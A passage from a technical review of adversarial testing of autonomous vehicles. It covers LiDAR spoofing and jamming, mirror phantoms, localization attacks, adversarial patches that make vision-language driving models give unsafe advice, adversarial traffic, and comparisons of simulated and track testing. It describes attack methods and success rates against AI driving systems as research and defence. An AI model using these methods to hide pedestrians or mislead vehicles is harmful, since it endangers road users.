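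Simulations still differ in which of these findings they include. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, assumes an attacker who synchronizes false pulses with a publicly known scan pattern, and describes this attacker as practical. For attacks that make false objects appear, that description is fair against older sensors but not against newer ones with random timing. A poor score on the benchmark therefore does not show that a car with a newer sensor would detect the same phantom.

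### Sensing at 60 km/h

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues investigated whether these attacks work on a moving car. None of the eight earlier physical studies they list had attacked a target moving faster than 5 km/h or more than 15 m away, and none had involved a vehicle controlled by driving software.

In the high-speed trials, a human drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road, past a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. The attack came from the roadside, at distances of up to 110 m. The team made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and counted the scans in which a detector missed the pedestrian. It tested two newer sensors, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, the latter chosen for its pulse fingerprinting. The team attacked the AT128 with a modified flood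 that adapts to the sensor's scan.

The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, missed without attack | Horizon, missed with attack | AT128, missed without attack | AT128, missed with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
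| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack clearly worked on the Horizon. Between 10 and 40 m, the detector never missed the pedestrian without an attack and almost always did with one. Speed made no obvious difference. However, the main result, a success rate of at least 96% up to the braking distance, is based on little data. A car at 60 km/h crosses 10 m in 0.6 seconds. At ten scans a second, four runs therefore produce about 24 scans in the 20–30 m band, and the 96% could be 23 of those 24.

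The AT128 results are more ambiguous. Beyond 40 m, the attack hid a pedestrian whom the detector would usually have found. Between 20 and 30 m, it made no measurable difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. Within 10 m, the detector did better under attack than without it, which is hard to explain except by an unreliable baseline. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success at shorter distances mainly to its failure to trigger on some scans.

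Whether the car can stop in time depends on how hard it brakes. Sato and colleagues use a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. With the decelerations from the stop-sign study, the distance is 23 m for a hard stop and 41 m for a gentle one. Without an attack, the detector on the AT128 found the pedestrian in every scan beyond 50 m and in 70% of scans between 40 and 50 m, early enough for either stop. Under attack, it found nothing beyond 40 m, which is too late for a gentle stop. A hard stop would have depended on the few scans between 40 and 23 m in which the detector still found the pedestrian, about three per approach at ten scans a second.

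The team also tried to make a VLP-32c, a 32-layer sensor with a predictable scan, detect a false wall from a vehicle moving at 60 km/h. The attack produced an average of 1,016 false points per scan between 20 and 30 m from the wall and 248 between 50 and 60 m. The higher figure is about a seventh of the 7,000 points achieved at short range in 2024, but five times the limit assumed in 2020. The paper says that hard braking would be inevitable, although this trial only counted points and did not test braking decisions.

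### A crash at 5 km/h

The closed-loop trial used a different vehicle, a small development platform with a VLP-32c. Autoware drove it and detected obstacles by grouping nearby points into clusters, so the result does not depend on a weakness in a particular neural network.

Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. With a hiding attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it. In a separate test, a false wall made the vehicle stop on an empty road and stay there as long as the attack lasted. These are system-level effects on a physical vehicle, and the false wall broadly confirms what Cao and colleagues had simulated six years earlier. The paper does not report the number of runs, so there is no violation rate to compare with other studies.

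| Trial | Who drove | Speed | Sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a pedestrian | Human | 10–60 km/h | Livox Horizon | Detector missed 96–100% of scans beyond 20 m |
| Hiding a pedestrian | Human | 10–60 km/h | Hesai AT128 | Detector missed every scan beyond 40 m at 60 km/h |
| False wall | Human | 60 km/h | VLP-32c | Up to about 1,000 false points per scan on average |
| Hiding an inflatable car | Autoware | Up to 5 km/h | VLP-32c | Vehicle hit it |
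| False wall | Autoware | Up to 15 km/h | VLP-32c | Vehicle stopped |

The trials with Autoware were slow because of the test site and the need to avoid damage. Sato and colleagues consider a crash at higher speed "very likely to be feasible". Their fast trials showed that the attack can follow a fast car, and their slow trials showed that Autoware acts on the corrupted scan. The inference is reasonable for an older sensor, but no trial combined high speed, driving software and a sensor with fingerprinting. The AT128 results suggest that such a trial could turn out differently.

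The low speed made the attack harder in one way and easier in others. At 5 km/h, a hard stop takes only 16 cm, so the attack had to keep the inflatable car hidden almost until contact. At 60 km/h, it could stop working 20 m earlier and the vehicle would still crash. But a target moving at walking pace is far easier to follow, and the attack had plenty of time to recover from a brief failure.

Sato and colleagues also told five LiDAR suppliers and eight autonomous driving companies about the attacks. According to the conference slides, one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate. The published trials did not include a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own protections.

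### What a sensor can check

Manufacturers introduced random timing and pulse fingerprinting to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Both also hinder attackers, though how much varies by sensor. In stationary tests of the AT128 and another fingerprinting sensor, the Hesai XT32, the 2024 flood removed at most 20% of the points in the targeted area, while the modified version removed 100% on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. On a third sensor, the Livox Mid-360, the fingerprint was so simple that the older attack was enough.

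The effect of widening the attacked sector also varied by sensor. When the team widened it from 10° to 60°, the share of points removed fell from 97% to 38% on the XT32, but only to 90% on the AT128. A simulation that assumes the same protection for every sensor with fingerprinting would be wrong for at least one of these three.

A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it needs more pulses. Sato and colleagues note that doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which may harm people's eyes. If the total power is fixed, using more of it for authentication would shorten the sensor's range. They recommend that manufacturers make the existing features as strong as they can, and that driving software detect the unusual noise that a flood leaves in the point cloud so that the car can slow down. An attacker could still force the car to slow, but that is much safer than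 letting it drive at speed towards a hidden pedestrian.

Detecting the noise does not recover the scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the jammed points contain almost no information about the real surroundings. It therefore reconstructs the point cloud from the full waveform, the record of received light over time, before the sensor reduces it to points. Most commercial sensors do not output this record, so the manufacturer would have to supply it or build in the defence.

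### False positions

LiDAR also tells a vehicle where it is. In scan matching, the localization software looks for the position at which the latest scan best fits an earlier scan or a stored map. Each point *i* contributes an error, and *J*ᵢ describes how that error changes as the estimated position moves. Near the best fit, shifting the estimate by a small amount *δ* raises the total squared error by about

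*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *H* = Σ *J*ᵢᵀ*J*ᵢ.

If this quantity is close to zero in some direction, the estimate can shift in that direction almost without constraint. A long plain wall, for example, fixes the car's distance from the wall but not its position along it. If an attacker corrupts one sector in a street surrounded by buildings, the remaining points can still fix the car's position. In an open area where the useful features lie close together, one corrupted sector may include nearly all of them. Nagata and colleagues turned this into a vulnerability score, which operators can also use to find weak parts of their own routes.

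The researchers then attacked three localization methods, first in simulation and then on a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c. The simulation figures in the table are average position errors at the most vulnerable sites.

| Method | Simulation, points replaced by noise | Simulation, false wall | Physical, points replaced by noise | Physical, false wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.8 m | 16.7 m | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
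| A-LOAM | 2.6 m | 4.1 m | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 3.8 m | 3.0 m | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper says that false walls were the more effective attack in simulation, while removing points was more effective in the physical tests. It suggests that the simulation overestimated the attacker, who in practice could add points to only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers. This explanation fits the results for KISS-ICP well, since the error from the false wall fell by more than two-thirds. For A-LOAM and hdl_localization, however, the false wall did about as much damage in the physical test as in simulation. A-LOAM's ranking changed because removing points had a larger effect than predicted, and for hdl_localization removal already caused the larger position error in simulation. The simulated errors also varied by several metres between runs, so part of the reversal may be chance.

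The claim that all three methods had errors above 4.2 m is true only for attacks that remove points. Even the smallest physical error, 2.8 m, is well over the 0.74 m a centred car has to drift to reach the line of a highway lane. However, these are errors in the estimated position, and the tests assumed a vehicle that located itself by LiDAR alone. The paper recommends adding an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation and does not respond to false light.

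*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) tested that advice and the assumption that places with many features are safe. Two of the three targeted methods, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine LiDAR with inertial data. The new attack varies the false points over time instead of showing a static wall. On a public driving dataset with simulated false points, it caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a static wall. Feeding inertial data into the same estimate is therefore weaker protection than the earlier paper suggested.

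The physical experiment took place indoors, with spoofing light aimed at a VLP-16 LiDAR that was paired with an inertial sensor. The success rate was close to 100% for all three methods, but each rate came from 100 software runs on the same recorded data with different random settings. The rates therefore measure how consistently the software fails on those recordings, not how often the physical attack would succeed. The test was also open-loop, meaning the false position did not steer anything. The attack needs a known scan pattern, and the paper acknowledges that newer sensors may limit it.

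The proposed defence, ISD-SLAM, makes one estimate of the vehicle's motion from LiDAR and another from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, then compares them. If they differ too much, it discards the LiDAR estimate, relies on the other sensors and restarts scan matching after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attacks' effects.

The share of correct alarms would be much lower on ordinary roads. If half the test data came from periods under attack, the two figures imply a false alarm in about 4% of normal periods. At that rate, nearly every alarm would be false where attacks are very rare. Nagata and colleagues also say that the detector is hard to tune for an unknown route. They did not test it against an attacker who knows about the comparison and shifts the position slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

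### Mirrors in a car park, collisions in CARLA

An attacker can also corrupt a scan with a mirror, without producing any light. If a pulse hits the mirror, continues to another surface and returns the same way, the sensor calculates its position as if the path were straight and records a point behind the mirror. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real object. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Seeing is Deceiving*, using a 128-layer Ouster sensor on a car in a closed car park. Random timing and pulse fingerprinting should not help, because the returning light is the sensor's own, but the team tested only one family of sensors.

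The team took all its measurements at about 8 km/h or less and in dry weather, and fitted formulas to them for where false points appear, how many there are and how likely they are. It then used the formulas to add points to LiDAR scans in CARLA. The advantage, as with filming printed stop signs before simulating the drive, is that the model of what an attacker can do comes from physical data. In the simulation, a car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened in all three mirror configurations reported.

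The formulas do not fully account for those three results. The paper reports about 200, 55 and 25 false points for the three configurations, but its point-count formula, with the coefficients in the appendix, gives about 142, 85 and 3. One coefficient may change with the mirror's angle, but the appendix lists a single value for it. In the first configuration, the stated distance is also just outside the range in which the paper's other formula predicts a phantom, though the car would presumably enter that range as it drove on. But the three points calculated for the third configuration are a doubtful reason for an emergency stop, so the third collision is weaker evidence than the physical basis of the simulation suggests.

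The collision also depends on the simulated drivers. CARLA's driving agent controlled the first car, and a basic car-following rule controlled the second. The second car would have stopped in time with a longer gap or faster reactions.

The team then let Autoware drive the real car towards the largest set of mirrors at 8 km/h. The car stopped for the phantom at each of the three mirror angles, sometimes in the middle of a turn. In related runs, Autoware's detector had labelled the phantom from the largest set as a vehicle, with 74% confidence, and the phantom from the smallest set as an unknown object. The physical test therefore supports the simulation result that the car stops for a dense phantom. The test did not include a following car, and it does not show how Autoware would respond to a phantom of 25 points or of three.

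The evidence for hiding objects with a mirror is more limited. A traffic cone 4 m ahead disappeared from the point cloud and from Autoware's map of occupied space, but the car was stationary during the scans. The system-level tests covered only phantoms. The mirror also stood between the car and the cone, so a car that drove on would have hit the mirror first.

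## End-to-end and vision-language driving models in simulation

If spoofed light puts a false wall in a LiDAR scan, a tester can check whether the object detector reports the wall. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate detector, so researchers either find a substitute for the detector's score or let the model drive in a simulator and record its collisions.

### Substitutes for a detector's score

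The usual substitute is trajectory error on recorded drives. If a human driver's next *T* positions were *y*₁ to *y*ₜ and the model plans *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*ₜ, the error is the average distance between them:

(1/*T*) Σ |*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

An error of 1 m is harmless on an empty road but means a crash if the human driver passed a parked van with half a metre to spare. Scores based on steering have the same weakness. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that counted an attack as successful if it changed the steering angle by more than a set amount, whether or not the car would have broken a traffic rule.

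A tester can also examine the network's internal values with a probe, a small separate model trained to read one fact from them, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those values, but the driving may not depend on it. Some driving models also produce readable outputs. Interfuser, for example, predicts a map of nearby objects along with the car's path, and a safety controller uses both.

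Vision-language driving models can also answer questions, so a tester can ask what is on the road or what the driver should do, and score the answer. A correct description does not guarantee a safe action, so this too is a component-level test unless the answer controls the car.

### The driving score

Sahu and colleagues let Transfuser and Interfuser drive in CARLA. Both models combine cameras with LiDAR. The study uses CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, *R*, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction:

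driving score = *R* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

The factor *p* is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. In one attacked run, Interfuser completed 74.66% of the route, had one collision and ran one red light. The published penalty is 0.35, or 0.5 × 0.7, so the collision must have been with a pedestrian. The driving score is 74.66 × 0.35 = 26.13.

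The team tested three attacks: the kind of blur that sound can cause in a stabilized camera, ghost objects, and coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference. It added all three digitally to the camera images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. The assumed attacker could neither query the driving model nor see its parameters. The simulation ran at 20 steps a second, and the attacks altered either every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image. The table gives the driving scores.

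| Attack | Transfuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – | 74.2 | – | – |
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, low severity | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
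| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur severely impaired both models' driving, even though their LiDAR data was intact. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, and Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route.

The other results are erratic. Interfuser scored 100 in three runs with stripes, but scored lower without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The infraction counts are whole numbers and the scores are exact products of the penalties, so each figure apparently comes from a single run of one 1,130 m route. On that route, one collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that a slight change in control can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves for the rest of the run. Their claim that stronger ghost objects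 do more damage holds in three of the six comparisons. Two show no difference, and in the other the weaker version did much more damage.

The score also combines infractions with route completion, so a car that barely moves can score about as badly as one that crashes repeatedly. Under continuous severe stripes, Transfuser completed 0.263% of the route, about 3 m, with no infractions, and scored 0.263. Under continuous blur, it had 11 collisions and scored 0.126. Readers can tell these cases apart only if a study also reports completion and infractions separately, as this one does.

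The team's detector, also called AD², compares images from three overlapping cameras and from two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly as clean or as one of the three attacks, while the best competing detector, CyberDet, got 98.1% right. It is also about 20 times smaller than CyberDet. However, it was trained on the same three attacks, and the test images came from another route in the same simulator. It raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 checks a second. The detector did not control the car in any test, so nobody knows whether its warnings would prevent a crash. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about the detector would need impractically precise sound or interference to evade it, but this argument does not cover the ghost objects, which are purely digital.

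### A stop sign made of two T-shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to make a driving model stop for patterns on pedestrians' clothing, which first required a model that obeys stop signs. Of the 27 CARLA driving agents in their test framework, only SimLingo, a vision-language model, stopped properly at a real sign and drove on without one. The team suspects the cause is the mild penalty for running a stop sign, since a car that runs one keeps 80% of its driving score. An agent that ignores real signs would also ignore false ones, so it could be mistaken for a robust one.

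The team designed the pattern against YOLO v5 and hid it in a picture of a red camellia. They had no access to SimLingo's network, but they matched the camera settings used for CARLA agents. They tested the pattern at a simulated junction after removing its stop sign. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture or two wore half each, and they either stood still or walked beside the car. The table shows the main set-ups, with ten runs each, and the average number of reports per run in SimLingo's language output.

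| Pedestrians | Stop-sign reports | Pedestrian reports | Full stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.4 | Not given |
| One walking, with pattern | 11.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Two standing, with pattern | 25.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Two walking, with pattern | 22.3 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Two walking, plain flower | 23.0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Two walking, ordinary shirts | 13.0 | 4.6 | 1 |

Walking beside the car affected the number of stops, with five in ten against none (*p* = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The paper omits this test because the odds ratio is infinite when one group has no stops, but the *p*-value is still defined.

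The evidence that the adversarial pattern mattered is much weaker. SimLingo stopped five times for the pattern, compared with three times for the plain flower (*p* = 0.65) and once for ordinary shirts (*p* = 0.14). On YOLO v5, the pattern produced a false stop sign in 32.6% of test images and the plain flower in only 0.7%, but this nearly 50-fold difference almost disappeared when SimLingo was driving. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that anyone could wear a red flower by accident, which makes this partly a safety problem.

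SimLingo's language output did not predict its driving well either. The model reported more stop signs when the two pedestrians stood still than when they walked, but the car never stopped for the standing pair. The researchers think walking kept the picture in view for longer and slowed the car gradually until it stopped. People beside the road may also have made the car drive more cautiously, although the team counted a stop only if the model was reporting a stop sign at the time.

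The component-level score, the number of stop-sign reports divided by the number of pedestrian reports, is hard to interpret. It was 13.9 for the most successful attack but 15 when no pedestrian was present, because the model sometimes reported a stop sign at the junction anyway and there were no pedestrians to report.

### Unsafe advice from a billboard

In the next two studies, the vision-language models gave driving advice, which the researchers scored. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compared Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, all using one forward camera in CARLA. In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing, with an adversarial patch on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, with a patch on a billboard. The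 attacker had black-box query access to the models.

The attack success rate was the share of sampled images for which the model recommended the attacker's chosen action, which was to accelerate at the crossing or turn right towards the barrier.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, highway | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with patch | Barrier mentioned, without and with patch |
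|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3%, 21.2% | 88.5%, 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7%, 34.8% | 91.2%, 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6%, 48.2% | 87.4%, 52.1% |

The patches made the models leave out hazards, but that does not explain all the bad advice. On the highway, OmniDrive mentioned the barrier in 58.3% of images and recommended turning right in 75.6%. These add up to 133.9%, so it must have done both in at least 33.9% of images. At the crossing, the same calculation gives an overlap of at least 16.6% for LeapVAD. The LeapVAD figure is less certain because the team searched the answers for keywords, including "crossing", so an answer saying the crossing was clear would count as noticing the pedestrian.

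The paper calls its experiments closed-loop, but it reports no collisions or lane departures, only the advice given on images sampled every half-second. It also argues that a filter requiring several images to agree would not help, because the longest unbroken run of bad advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 images. However, the billboard became visible from about 80 m, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, long enough for about seven samples. An average run of 7.8 images on the highway is therefore impossible unless the car was slower or the sampling faster than stated. A three-second run would still get past a filter that requires only a few images to agree.

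Neither study reports a control with an ordinary advertisement in place of the patch. The camellia result makes it worth testing how often a striking picture has the same effect when it was not designed as an attack.

The method description names only Dolphins as the model the team queried while designing the patches. If they queried no other model, the figures for the other two already measure transfer between models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested transfer explicitly in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designing one patch for each model and trying it on all three. The table gives attack success at the crossing, with five trials per combination and 8 to 12 images per trial.

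| Patch designed for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The paper defines the transfer rate as a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. By that formula, the LeapVAD patch's transfer rate to OmniDrive is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, which results from dividing by OmniDrive's own 84.4% instead. The highway table has the same error, which affects the conclusions. Fernandez and colleagues call Dolphins the model most exposed to patches made for other models and say that OmniDrive's different image encoder partly protects it. When the formula is applied consistently, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming transfer rate at the crossing, at 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81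 for LeapVAD.

These rankings are fragile because there were only 40 to 60 images per combination. The evidence is stronger for the broader finding that, in both scenarios, every patch made every other model give unsafe advice in more than half of the images. One patch designed for all three models succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of images. Combining the models' answers lowered attack success by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the paper says it stayed around 60%. The study attributes 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image encoder, so changing the language model but keeping the encoder would probably offer little protection.

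### Other vehicles as the adversary

All the attacks described so far make a harmless scene look like something else. In adversarial traffic, the difficulty comes from another vehicle that cuts in, brakes suddenly or contests a junction. A car could have accurate sensors and perfect perception and still fail such a test by planning badly.

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for this kind of test. The platform simulates traffic using recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and an image generator turns the simulated traffic into realistic camera pictures, so the team can test UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models trained on real images.

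Each test has two runs. In the first, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the tested model drives. The platform then considers 32 predicted paths for one of the other vehicles and ranks them by

*p* × *c*^*a* × e^(−*bJ*)

where *p* is the predicted probability of the path, *c* is larger the sooner the path would hit the tested car, *J* measures jerky motion, and *a* and *b* are weights. The vehicle follows the highest-scoring path in the second run. The adversary therefore has the benefit of hindsight about where the tested car will go, but its path still has to resemble ordinary driving.

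Over more than 500 traffic segments, UniAD's completion rate fell from 86.7% to 39.8% and VAD's from 80.6% to 40.8%. Their driving scores fell from 0.683 to 0.356 and from 0.615 to 0.340, respectively. This score multiplies route completion by an average that includes collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. CARLA's driving score is calculated differently, so a 0.356 here cannot be compared with a 35.6 in CARLA.

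The generated images complicate the results because UniAD detected objects less accurately in them, with an average precision of 18.46, compared with 37.93 on the real images. The platform used generated images both with and without adversarial traffic, so image quality alone does not explain the drop in performance under adversarial traffic. But poor detection may matter more when another car suddenly cuts in than when traffic flows smoothly. The tested model could also update its plan only twice a second. At 30 mph, the car travels 6.7 m between updates, which is a serious handicap in an emergency.

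Geng and colleagues also do not report how a reference driver performed on the same segments, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable even for a good driver.

### Fail2Drive and unfamiliar roads

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) did include such a reference. The benchmark tests how CARLA driving models cope with unfamiliar scenes that no attacker has arranged, such as animals crossing, badly parked cars or a road completely blocked by hay bales. It has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA situation and the other an altered version from one of 17 new types. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them can be solved.

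The learned models did much worse. The table gives average success rates over three runs of the benchmark.

| Model | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

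The seven learned models dropped by an average of 22.8% relative to their own starting points, or 15 percentage points. The size of the drop can be misleading because the models start from such different levels. Orion, for example, lost the least but still failed more than half of the altered routes.

PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned models on familiar routes and the largest drop. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so better perception would not have helped it. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ failed when they removed the warning sign instead. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular object, without learning that they have to avoid an obstacle in the lane.

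In another scenario, a wall blocked the road, and in four of the five versions it had a life-size photograph of a road on it. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph. All four models that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed in detail scored zero. The photograph cannot fully explain this, because PlanT does not use images and the fifth wall had no road on it.

The models' readable outputs did not reliably predict how they would drive. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but planned to continue at full speed and crashed into it. With a car parked at an odd angle, it got the angle wrong but sometimes still drove around the car. When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that did not exist, and it collided in 87% of cases.

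Snow and stickers on stop signs had no effect on three of the four models. For the fourth, SimLingo, stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognized the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction. The infraction rate alone therefore does not distinguish stopping too early from running a stop sign.

### What exists outside the simulator

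None of these studies printed a pattern, filmed one or drove a physical car.

| Study | Real material in the test | What changed in the simulation | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | None | Camera images | Collisions, red lights, route completed |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | None | Pedestrians' clothing | Full stops |
| Fernandez and colleagues, both studies | None | Roadside advertisements | Advice on sampled images |
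| Geng and colleagues | Recorded traffic; models and image generator trained on real images | One vehicle's path | Collisions, route completed |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | None | Objects, layouts and road users | Success on short routes |

Fernandez and colleagues describe their patches as physically realizable because they kept the colours within a printable range and used existing advertising panels. They also write that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems, citing two papers from 2017 and 2020. "Reliably" is too strong, because sign patterns that had already worked as physical prints on several models still failed in 28 of the 30 combinations tried on four production cars. For the sensor attacks in CARLA, someone would first have to show that sound or interference can produce the same distortions on the same images in a moving car.

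Fail2Drive makes a more modest claim, that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Even "necessary" is debatable. A model trained on real roads might fail in CARLA because the simulated images differ from those it was trained on, yet stop for a real lorry across the road. The same model name can also refer to different networks. The UniAD in Fail2Drive was trained on CARLA data, while the one that Geng and colleagues tested was trained on real images, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. PlanT's failures depend least on how realistic the images are, because it doesn't take images as input. They are good evidence that training on a narrow set of situations can produce a planner that ignores obstacles, whatever sensors it has.

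Simulation can also give a slow model unlimited time to respond. In Sahu and colleagues' tests, CARLA waited for the driving model's response before advancing the simulation by a twentieth of a second. LeapVAD's slower reasoning process uses GPT-4 over a network connection. At 30 km/h, a physical car travels 8.3 m for each second it waits for an answer, so a model that responds safely in a paused simulation could still brake too late on a road.

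## The same tests in simulation and on physical vehicles

A driving model may perform better or worse on a real road than in CARLA, and the direct way to find out is to run the same test in both. If the results disagree, there is either a false alarm, where the car fails only in simulation, or a missed failure, where it fails only in the physical test. Researchers have published enough detail to count false alarms and missed failures for one full-size car and one small car, both tested without an attacker.

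### A right turn at a Californian test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a track in Concord, California. The car ran version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo and detected obstacles by LiDAR. The team scanned and photographed part of the track to build a digital twin, or virtual copy, for the LGSVL simulator.

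The tests used one scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. Three values vary: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre but its side is only 0.95 m away, so a run can count as unsafe when the pedestrian is beside the car, even without a near miss.

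The team simulated 1,294 random combinations of these values, and 2% were unsafe. It then picked seven cases for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but had similar timings to unsafe ones, and two were safe and surrounded by other safe cases. On the track, at the end of a countdown, a staff member manually triggered a motor that pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set this up and another half-day for the runs.

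| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

On the track, five of the eight runs that repeated a case unsafe in simulation were also unsafe (62.5%), including one collision, and 14 of the 15 that repeated a safe case were safe (93.3%). The other three unsafe predictions were false alarms (37.5%), and one of the six unsafe track runs repeated a case that was safe in simulation (16.7%). An association this strong would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.009 by Fisher's exact test, if repeated runs of a case are independent). But the 95% intervals for the share of correct predictions are wide, at 24% to 91% for the unsafe predictions and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones.

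The low share of missed failures also depends on which cases the team picked. Eight of the 23 track runs repeated a simulated failure, but such failures made up only 2% of the simulations. If the track rates held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the roughly 26 that were unsafe in simulation would also be unsafe on the track, as would one in fifteen of the other 1,268, or about 85. The simulator would then have missed about 85 of 101 track failures, or 84%.

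That is probably too pessimistic, because ten of the 15 runs in the "safe" row came from cases chosen for being close to a simulated failure. The five runs of the safest cases produced no violation, but that is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 52%, so the experiment can't show how many failures the simulator would miss across the whole scenario. It better supports the narrower claim that simulation is a good way to pick track tests, since five of the eight runs picked this way exposed a failure.

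Repeated track runs of the same case also differed. In one case that was safe in simulation, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. All four mismatches in the table come from cases with mixed outcomes on the track. Of these, one case that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of four track runs and another in three of four, while a third case, safe in simulation, was unsafe in one of three. A simulator that gives one verdict per case could match at most 19 of the 23 runs, as LGSVL did. To do better, a simulator would have to predict how often each case fails.

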